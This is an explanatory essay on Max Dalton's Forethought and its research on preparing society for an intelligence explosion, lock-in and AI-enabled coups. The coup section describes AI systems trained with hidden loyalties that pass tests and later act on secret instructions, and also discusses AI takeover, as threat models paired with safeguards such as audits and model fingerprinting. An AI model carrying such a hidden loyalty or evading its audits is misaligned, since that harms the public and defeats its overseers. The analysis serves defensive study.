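# Max Dalton on steering society through the transition to advanced AI

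## Max Dalton, Forethought and the record of his views

Max Dalton is the director and one of the four founders of Forethought, a small research nonprofit that studies how society should handle the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. His staff biography, *Max Dalton*, lists a first-class Oxford degree in philosophy, politics and economics, then a master's in economics, specialising in the economics of technological change. Before Forethought he was Executive Director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He spent seven years at the Centre and in 2018 helped launch a new version of the movement's discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum.

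Dalton, Forethought's director, appears never to have published an essay, talk or interview on AI and society under his name alone. His public record consists of a launch statement issued with his cofounders in March 2025, a fundraising post he wrote that November, and scattered forum comments. His colleagues wrote the long papers that made Forethought known, and these don't necessarily reflect his own views, which are therefore hard to determine.

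### The vocabulary

Forethought uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual work. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define it slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic and military ones. They work at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds such a system with today's methods. They worry about a failure of alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them.

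An intelligence explosion is one route to superintelligence. Human researchers currently improve AI by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI systems took over most of that work, each improvement in AI would help produce the next one sooner. If this feedback were strong enough, AI capabilities, and after them technology in general, would advance far faster than before. The feedback might be too weak for that, since new ideas could become harder to find faster than AI systems became better at finding them.

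People who take this possibility seriously often worry about lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. One example would be a dictatorship whose soldiers and police were all machines, and so never mutinied. Alignment research alone would not prevent this, because the machines might be obeying their owner perfectly. Forethought's founders use the term "AI macrostrategy" for research on how society as a whole should handle advanced AI, as distinct from technical work on particular systems.

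### The launch statement of March 2025

Dalton founded Forethought with Will MacAskill, a philosopher who cofounded the effective altruism movement; Tom Davidson, previously a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Work began in mid-2024 with shared documents and a series of seminars. The founders built the organisation out of the older Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, in which MacAskill had also been involved, but they regard it as a new team and project.

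They announced it publicly on 11 March 2025. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Forethought*, lists Sidhu-Brar as having posted the announcement there, while Dalton posted the copy on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The text is in the first person plural throughout and sets out a group's position. It is still the fullest statement of views on AI that Dalton has put his name to.

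Forethought's founders began by saying that they thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what a person can do intellectually, might come soon. They gave "modal timelines to mostly-automated AI R&D in the next 2-8 years", which, counting from the launch, means March 2027 to March 2033. A modal timeline is the date a forecaster considers most likely, though someone whose modal date is 2029 can still think the event will probably happen later. The milestone is narrower than superintelligence. It is the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI, so the loop described above could close. In November 2026, Davidson wrote in Forethought's newsletter that evidence for shorter timelines is also evidence that an intelligence explosion is more likely.

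From timing the founders moved to consequences. AI of this kind "might significantly accelerate technological progress", and they expected the acceleration to bring many separate challenges. Two of these were already familiar, misaligned AI and engineered pandemics. The others they named were:

- control over newly invented weapons of mass destruction
- the rights that digital minds ought to have
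- oversight of armed forces that machines largely run
- the danger of a slide into dictatorship or authoritarian rule

They added that they did not yet have a good understanding of what the change would look like or how to navigate it.

The founders then made the claim on which the rest of the project depends: "Society is not prepared." They didn't argue for it in the statement, but pointed readers to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper released the same day that makes the case at length. The sentence shows that Dalton holds the conclusion, but not which of the supporting arguments he finds persuasive or how much weight he puts on any of them.

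The founders said they wanted to achieve "a really great future" as well as avoid disaster. They suggested that reaching a near-best future might matter even more than avoiding existential catastrophe, the main goal of most earlier work on the very long-term future. They proposed research to describe a "viatopia", their word for a state of the world from which a very good future is very likely to follow, whatever that future contains. They also proposed studying how to allocate the resources of space and how to deal with AI's effects on persuasion and on what people believe.

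In the statement, the founders said they tended to think that problems other than alignment were especially neglected, but were not confident that they had found the best way to frame the work. They planned to stay small, hire slowly, and take strange-sounding ideas seriously if they were plausible and important. Senior researchers would follow their own judgement and publish freely, with no "party line". The founders planned to write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and leave direct work with policymakers to others.

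Forethought relaxed that last resolution fairly quickly. By late 2025 it had hired Stefan Torges to turn research into action, and its staff were also advising people at the leading AI companies. *Donate*, Forethought's standing appeal to donors, lists policy proposals among Torges's tasks, along with technical methods for finding "secret loyalties" in AI systems, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person or faction.

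### The director's job, and the money

Dalton's work at Forethought seems to be mostly management. In autumn 2025, a research fellow who had joined about six weeks earlier wrote that Dalton managed most of the staff, gave systematic feedback every week and sought criticism of himself. The fellow was commenting on *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a recruitment post by Lizka, another researcher there. Lizka wrote the post because Dalton had asked for help drafting a note about the open jobs. Lizka warned him that it would be idiosyncratic and include criticism, and he encouraged it anyway. Forethought then had nine people, six of them researchers.

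In comments under that post, Dalton gave one of his few recorded views on how this kind of research should bring about change. He wrote that everyone at Forethought cared about the work having an impact and that the team discussed priorities with this in mind. He called this approach "contestable" and said it could be bad for people who do their best work out of pure curiosity. He hoped that hiring Torges would let researchers concentrate on research while someone else made sure it had an impact. He also warned that they were still early in working this out and might not succeed.

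The nearest thing to an essay by Dalton is a short appeal for donations, *Forethought has room for more funding*. Forethought's shared forum account posted it on 21 November 2025, but it opens with "I lead Forethought" and continues in the first person singular. Dalton argued that the organisation would soon have more good candidates than it could pay, so extra money would, in expectation, buy more good macrostrategy research. He thought this style of work had a strong track record. He also called it a "high variance bet", because Forethought was young, its research depended on occasional large successes, and its expected benefit was hard to quantify. Donors would be giving fairly unrestricted support to a research programme that might change direction.

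At its launch, Forethought had two wealthy donors and enough money to last until about March 2026. It told prospective donors on the funding platform Manifund that by late 2025 it had raised $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) put the 2026 budget at $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts, or $5.1 million for about 16, and asked for $3.9 million to fund the larger plan until June 2027. Two grant advisers, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), had endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to donors. A reader asked Dalton why Coefficient had not closed the gap with money from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of its funding. He replied that, as he understood it, Coefficient was still keen, but Good Ventures had recently confirmed that Forethought did not currently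 fit its preferences. He said he could not speak to Good Ventures' reasons.

In its fundraising material, Forethought cites as a precedent the early work on AI risk by Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, whose ideas spread surprisingly fast and helped create the present field. The precedent is real, but the list includes only people whose speculative research caught on, with no count of those whose research did not. For its own work, Forethought cites, among other things, its influence on the problem rankings of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where extreme concentration of power now ranks second. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, wrote on Manifund that Forethought had raised several research areas he had not previously considered or prioritised. All of this is stronger evidence that the ideas spread among people already inclined to listen than that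 they have made anyone safer.

A Manifund commenter named Serhat asked in 2026 what independently verifiable outcome would show that the research was working, and what finding would persuade Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Serhat's example was a paper on whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. One of its key estimates, the return on research effort in computer vision, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes the threshold for an explosion. Dalton had in effect conceded part of this criticism the year before, when he told donors that he did not know how to calculate the value of the work. He described the gamble and asked for the money on those terms. That seems fair enough for private donors, but it would not satisfy somebody who wanted to base a law on the research.

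### Whose views are whose

The fundraising post and the forum replies are in Dalton's own words, but they are much more about hiring, money and running a research group than about the future of society. His only AI-related comment on LessWrong is about a formatting fault in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. His other comments there cover topics such as long Covid and British puddings. In the fundraising thread, the director of operations, not Dalton, told a reader that Forethought was happy to take donations from employees of AI companies but monitored what share of its income they made up.

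People other than Dalton wrote Forethought's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper that accompanied the launch. According to Rose Hadshar's staff page on Forethought's site, she, Davidson and Lukas Finnveden wrote the report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, and she and Davidson wrote a study of what might follow once AI and robots could expand industry by themselves. MacAskill posted the Better Futures essays, on making the future very good as well as surviving to see it. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) discusses how companies should shape the dispositions of their systems. Dalton wrote none of the nine signed articles in the newsletter between 20 October and 18 November 2026, and he does not appear in any of the four podcast episodes from July to September 2026 on Forethought's *Follow our research* page.

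Forethought's posts are easy to misattribute because it often uses a shared account. That account published Dalton's appeal for funds, as well as pieces on risk-averse AI and data centres in space. Its profile is also written in the collective voice, and says the future might bring "economic abundance and better collective decision-making", or else AI-enabled dictatorships and new bioweapons. Dalton presumably agrees, though this is inferred from his job.

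It would be safer to infer Dalton's views from Forethought's if its director decided the organisation's positions. Lizka reported working almost entirely on self-chosen projects, with advice from colleagues and no instruction from above. MacAskill, worried that outsiders might take Forethought for "the Will MacAskill org", listed subjects on which its members disagree, including whether the better-futures perspective is completely off-base. That perspective is half of the aim in the launch statement, so even this joint statement leaves some doubt about how firmly each founder holds each part of it. Dalton has not written separately about which parts he would defend hardest.

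## Why Forethought says society must prepare before superintelligence arrives

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, gives the full argument that society is unprepared. They argue roughly that AI systems will come to do the work of human researchers, and that AI research labour will then grow so quickly that a century of technological progress fits into a decade or less. The new technologies will force a series of large, hard-to-reverse decisions on people and institutions that cannot speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some of the preparation has to happen now, because later AI systems will be able to help with some of these decisions but not all of them.

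The launch statement includes the first steps of the argument below, from automated AI research to a series of separate challenges. It contains no growth calculation, and the founders wrote "might" where MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote "likely". Dalton has therefore put his name to a weaker argument.

### Why speed is a problem

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by imagining that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

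If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, only the dates would change, so the trouble comes from whatever stays slow. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its normal pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also move at fixed speeds. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires them to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

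### The growth calculation

The calculation compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. AI research effort is the useful thinking that all running AI systems contribute to research, counted in equivalent human researchers. Nobody measures it directly, so MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate its growth from the inputs.

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. Forethought assumes that developers could use all of this gain to run more copies of a model at a fixed level of ability, which gives about ten times as many copies on the same hardware each year. The hardware available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year.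 Multiplying the two means AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, or 2,400%, which is 600 times the growth rate of human research effort.

The faster growth of AI research hardly matters while AI does little of the total. But if AI and human researchers each contribute one unit, then a year later the humans contribute 1.04 and the AI systems 25, raising the total from 2 to about 26.

The authors don't assume that current trends will last. For the decade after AI matches human researchers, they use two scenarios:

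| Yearly growth | Current trend | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | none | 2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Compute for running models | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| Human research effort | 1.04x | 1.04x | 1.04x |

To get from research effort to technology they borrow a standard formula from growth economics:

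growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With the number of researchers growing at 4% a year, technology growth settles at λ × 4% ÷ β, or 1.25% a year.

Making a century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate. Research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once, then grow 40% a year for ten years, for a total rise of roughly 600-fold. In the conservative scenario, research effort rises about ten million-fold, which by the same formula is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

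Thinking is only part of research, which also needs laboratories, equipment and time for experiments to finish. The authors therefore raise their requirement to a 10,000-fold increase. They write that even their conservative projection yields ten billion-fold growth, although their table gives ten million-fold. This looks like a slip, and the smaller figure is still a thousand times what they need.

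### Which assumptions carry the result

The argument depends mostly on AI systems being able to take over almost all the thinking that research involves. If people still had to choose every research direction, research would have to wait for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach this point within two decades, and fairly likely within years.

The calculation would still hold if AI progress slowed considerably, but not by as much as one passage suggests. The authors write that total research labour would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. This is true, but a hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which compounds to about a ninefold increase over a decade, far short of the 600-fold increase the formula requires.

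The weakest point seems to be the assumption that huge numbers of AI researchers can usefully work in parallel. In a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell, the authors try a formula in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because some experiments have to wait for earlier ones. A ten-million-fold increase in effort gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, against a target of 15%, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". The case is slightly weaker than that figure suggests, because effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. Averaged over the ten years, the formula gives growth of about 10.6% a year, or about seventy years of progress, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

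Their main answer is that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while drug trials and particle physics moved slowly. AI systems could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best possible experiments. This is a fair defence of the headline figure, but a century of progress concentrated in software and mathematics would bring different dangers from one that also produced new weapons and robot factories.

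The authors give roughly even odds that AI will improve itself in an accelerating loop, but their conservative scenario doesn't depend on this. It assumes only that the world doesn't agree to slow down. In October 2026, Avi Parrack argued in Forethought's newsletter that the United States could afford to pace frontier AI because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power.

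### What makes a development a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled significantly affects the value of present and future life. In a footnote, they set the threshold at a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation where everybody is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. A development counts if decisions about it shift the expected value of the future by at least that much. Nobody can measure this, so in practice applying the term is a matter of judgement. The definition is still useful because it is broader than existential risk. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources could qualify, even though humanity would keep most of its potential.

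One grand challenge is takeover by the people who control superintelligence. A sitting leader could seize total power using automated forces, which would never mutiny. Insiders could hide instructions in the military's AI, or a company at the technological frontier could build its own army. Economic growth could have a similar effect without violence. If growth keeps accelerating and one country is slightly ahead of another on the same growth curve, the ratio between their economies keeps rising. In the authors' toy example, the leader's economy is about 20 times its rival's after one period and about 150 times after two.

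New weapons raise questions about how to use them, defend against them and govern them by treaty. Forethought calculates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so a state might build such a force in secret. Defensive inventions can be dangerous too. A nuclear power with effective missile defences could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to attack sooner. If robots could build factories that built more robots, industry might double every few years or even months, and nuclear arsenals could grow with it.

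The legal status of digital beings is hard to settle because nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious, and companies could profit from either answer. A firm that sells AI companions wants them to act as if they have feelings, while a firm that sells AI labour may prefer systems that deny having any. If society wrongly refuses protection, it could create vast numbers of beings that live like factory-farmed chickens. If it grants rights carelessly, for example by giving each running copy a vote, most political power would go to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. Rights that give AI systems more freedom might speed up gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, or they might give those systems less reason to deceive anyone.

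### Could aligned AI solve these problems later?

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to superintelligence if they get alignment right, but argue that other problems will arise too early for that. An AI system that was very good at biology but not superintelligent could help somebody design a pathogen before anybody had a superintelligence to ask about defences.

Other opportunities expire. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty. Once one side knows it has won, it has little reason to sign. Slow institutions take years to reform even with good advice, and early rules tend to last, as the internet's early protocols and laws have. An aligned superintelligence might also serve only one faction, leaving others without its help.

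The best counter-reply is that deciding early can be a mistake. Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, told Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and he wants people to build AI systems they can trust to do moral philosophy. If he is right, a constitution or code of digital rights that people write in a hurry could be as hard to undo as the disasters it was meant to prevent, and its writers would be less capable than later AI systems.

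This seems right about detailed, permanent settlements. It is much less persuasive against measures that keep options open, such as a promise not to exploit a technological lead. A handover also requires early decisions, including which systems to trust and whether humans could take power back. Moorhouse was sceptical that AI systems could become good enough at philosophy by evaluating themselves, and people may be unable to recognise philosophy better than their own. Current models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments in a test by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

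Both sides of this dispute assume that someone manages to align superintelligence. If AI takeover is nearly certain, most of the other challenges hardly matter.

### The evidence of late 2026

The newest evidence is about the first step of the argument, in which AI learns to do AI research and speeds it up. It is much weaker evidence about technology in general, and AI research is a favourable case for automation because its experiments run on computers.

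METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

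Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. METR's judgement still deserves weight because its staff saw the redacted evidence.

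By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, according to its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI was automating some components, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Then on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

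These statements are compatible because AI can do much of the work while the overall pace stays the same, if each advance has become harder to find. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Kavukcuoglu also did not claim that the loop runs on its own, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The October report is better evidence about pace than a chief executive's interview.

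METR's update of 20 November gives mixed evidence on whether AI can substitute for human researchers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track the length of task, in skilled human time, that models complete with 50% success. This length now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse had used a doubling time of seven months and expected AI to automate many month-long tasks within three to six years. At the new rate, models would reach tasks that take a working month in less than a year. But replacing researchers also requires being good at deciding what is worth testing, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reported.

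It is harder to say whether the speed-up will reinforce itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment, calculates how much extra research labour a doubling of progress implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress sped up, it must have more than doubled its pace, perhaps to 2.5 to 3 times the earlier rate. Finding algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, and by more as ideas get harder to find. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold rise in labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. A large increase in labour has therefore produced a fairly modest acceleration, as one would expect if experiments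 were scarce.

Tom Davidson's response is more cautious than many, though he says in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the Anthropic findings moved him strongly towards shorter timelines and moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He splits the feedback loop into three links. First, better AI has produced far more research labour than he expected. Second, that labour has raised total research effort without hitting a limit on computing power so far. This counts against economists who thought such a limit would bind almost at once, but it could still bind later. Third, research effort has turned into better AI slightly more readily than he expected. Overall, he writes, it "still could go either way".

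Davidson adds that automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and that "we can't handle that". If so, the case for preparing early does not depend on an intelligence explosion, although that speedup would fall far short of compressing a century of technological progress into a decade.

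## How institutions and collective decisions could prevent bad lock-in

Rapid change would be less worrying if people could correct its mistakes afterwards. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains why they might not be able to. He argues that societies have kept changing partly because nobody could stop them. Rulers die, children don't copy their parents' values exactly, and founders can't make an institution keep to its original purpose. Advanced AI could remove all of these limits. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot.

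MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain after it. He prefers it because the term "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, which would exclude a dictator who could change course at any time but never does. Under this definition, lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, the dependence of later outcomes on earlier choices, and there is no sharp line between the two.

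### How lock-in could happen

The clearest mechanism is a constitution enforced by AI. A government that dominated the world militarily could train an AI system to understand its constitution and aim to enforce it. It could then build all its police and military robots to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to that system. It would store copies of the system in several places so that no single accident could destroy it. It would also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals, since AI systems may change as they learn. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the American constitution means. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's robots would obey the treaty.

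Rulers and their values could also stop dying out. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training a close AI imitation of himself, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime might not need surveillance if it could design its citizens to approve of it. Democracies could also lock in their values without meaning to. If moral progress depends partly on new generations disagreeing with their elders, a society that designs its successors to share its morals would lose that source of progress.

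Early control of resources could have the same effect. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first owners could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would own nearly everything, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

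Leaders could gain permanent control in stages. If they are secure for ten years, they could use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

### Do present choices wash out?

The usual objection is that the effects of present choices fade over very long periods. People who make it often treat extinction as the one exception, because it is permanent. They conclude that nobody can predictably improve the quality of the distant future, and that anyone who cares about it should work on survival.

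MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of space. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty after human extinction. If the replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than it first appears, the figure he gives as an example.

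AI takeover raises the same problem, since AI systems that displaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is already judging one future civilisation worse than another. They would need to explain why they can make that judgement about AI but can't make one between, say, American and Chinese dominance.

This works well against people who worry only about extinction and AI takeover, but it doesn't answer sceptics who think nobody can predict any effect on the distant future. MacAskill needs the mechanisms above to answer them, and those mechanisms depend on several assumptions. Artificial general intelligence has to arrive fairly soon, and he cites forecasters on the website Metaculus who gave it a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. Somebody also has to align AI well enough that it serves the same goals for a very long time.

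Lock-in also lasts only if outsiders fail to upset it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that ruled Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so lock-in "forever" isn't really at issue. That seems right, but a billion years of bad government would still be worth worrying about.

The hardest assumption to defend is that people today can tell which lasting effects would be good. MacAskill has a decent case that dictatorship would be bad, because people who seize total power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and nobody can make them listen to opposing arguments. But he admits he has no good answers about who should own the stars, or how people and digital beings should share a society. His reply therefore supports postponing those decisions much more than making any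 particular one. His personal judgement is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover.

### Keeping options open

MacAskill suggests what to do about this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warns that many of his ideas will probably prove misguided or even harmful. Much of the essay is about delay. For example, governments could restrict the seizure of resources in space, or agree to slow the intelligence explosion. He thinks American and Chinese leaders would both want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, since they might lose power too. A country with a secure lead could also pause without falling behind. It could promise to share the gains, because a guaranteed 80% of enormous gains is better than an 80% chance of all of them.

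Dalton's proposals for preventing autocracy have two aims that can conflict. He wants to keep democracies ahead of autocracies through faster AI development, tighter security against theft and export controls on chips. He also wants to stop any single country from dominating, because even a democracy could become autocratic once its rulers no longer needed human workers or soldiers. He therefore suggests developing AI through a multinational project, or giving America's allies a larger part in making chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain. He concedes that some of these measures could worsen an arms race.

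If power stays distributed, groups will have to make many of the big decisions, and MacAskill thinks they currently make such decisions badly. In most elections, a voter names one candidate and gives no information about the others. He considers several other methods far better, including approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. He knows of no major institution that has adopted the research on voting methods to a significant degree. A new voting method shifts the balance of power, so those who benefit from the old one tend to resist it. This suggests that the best time to introduce a better method is when founders are designing a new institution, before anyone holds power in it. MacAskill proposes using AI simulations to compare voting procedures at that stage.

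He also gives an argument against sharing out decisions. Suppose a good future requires the right answers to two separate questions. Two independent decision-makers who are each right half the time will both be right only a quarter of the time. A single decision-maker who gets either both answers right or both wrong would do better, even if right only 40% of the time. MacAskill accepts the logic but warns that people are bad at judging who is responsible enough for this role, especially when judging themselves. This objection seems decisive in practice, because the argument works only if someone can choose the right ruler in advance.

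Dalton uses "deliberative AI" to mean systems that help people reason and decide, for example by checking facts, forecasting or advising politicians. He guesses that society is more likely to rely on such advice too little than too much, partly because procurement rules and privacy concerns slow governments down. He suggests that an independent agency could rate AI models by how far they improve their users' beliefs and decisions.

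### Three dangers and their safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed institutional proposals, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that AI could provide soldiers who never mutiny and also replace the officials and workers whose cooperation even dictators need today. They say the report does not represent the views of the many people who commented on it, including Dalton.

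The most obvious danger is AI that is loyal to an individual leader. In one scenario, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The proposed safeguards are a rule that military AI must refuse unlawful commands and limits on how many machines one person can direct. Separate officers could each control a small group, or large groups could act only after several people approved. A more tentative proposal is that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

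Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against, because a system could pass its tests and act on its secret instructions later. A chief executive whose engineers were all AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including military systems. The authors recommend independent audits of the models, their training data and their code, and having different human teams control different stages of development. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and check it regularly. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty trained in from the start.

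A small group might also gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The safeguard is to give several independent bodies access, and to tell legislators and outside auditors what the systems can do. How widely to share access depends on the capability. Strategic advice could usually go to almost everyone, while hacking ability should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Weapons research should stay restricted, with more than one branch of government overseeing it. The authors also oppose merging AI development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

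A powerful leader might simply remove the safeguards, a risk acknowledged in the coup report. But according to the report, nobody could unilaterally remove some of them, such as technically enforced contract terms, and some leaders only try to seize power when they see a clear opportunity. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar also said that existing checks and balances work at human speed and might not survive a government or company whose AI workforce moved far faster.

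In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, written for Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, Stefan Torges estimated that there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. He based this on gut estimates, some of which he fed into a simple model, so the exact figure means little.

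His ranking of the routes is more useful. In it, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. If this is right, government oversight of AI companies guards against the smaller risk, from company leaders, but could increase the risk from heads of government unless legislatures and courts have enough access to restrain the executive too.

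### Tools for judging claims and making agreements

Safeguards like these need people who can tell what is happening and act together. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series of proposals for AI tools that might help. Dalton was one of many people who gave input on it. The tools are mostly concepts, though some have early versions.

One group of tools would help people judge what to trust. The social network X already lets readers attach corrections to posts, and displays those that people across the political spectrum find helpful. In Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), Oly Sourbut, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob (credited on Forethought's author page *Oly Sourbut*) propose extending this to the whole internet, with AI writing the notes and predicting which ones readers would accept. They estimate a cost of 1 to 10 cents for each short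 post, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Other tools would trace a claim back to its original evidence, or score public figures on whether their predictions came true.

The authors hope to make honesty advantageous. In a society where people usually expose lies, liars suffer for lying and most public information is reliable. Where lying is normal, nobody gets punished for it and honest people struggle to be believed. Each situation tends to sustain itself, so introducing good tools at the right time could have a lasting effect.

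Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in April 2026, covers tools for reaching and keeping agreements. An AI mediator could interview 3 to 300 people privately, map where they agreed, and revise a proposal until it had broad support. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from 2024, did a version of this. More ambitiously, an AI auditor could inspect a rival's confidential records, answer only the questions both sides had agreed on, and then delete the data. This could allow the two sides to verify an agreement to slow AI development, though the auditor would have to be extremely reliable. "Charter tech" would check a proposed constitution or set of rules for loopholes and likely failures before anyone adopted it.

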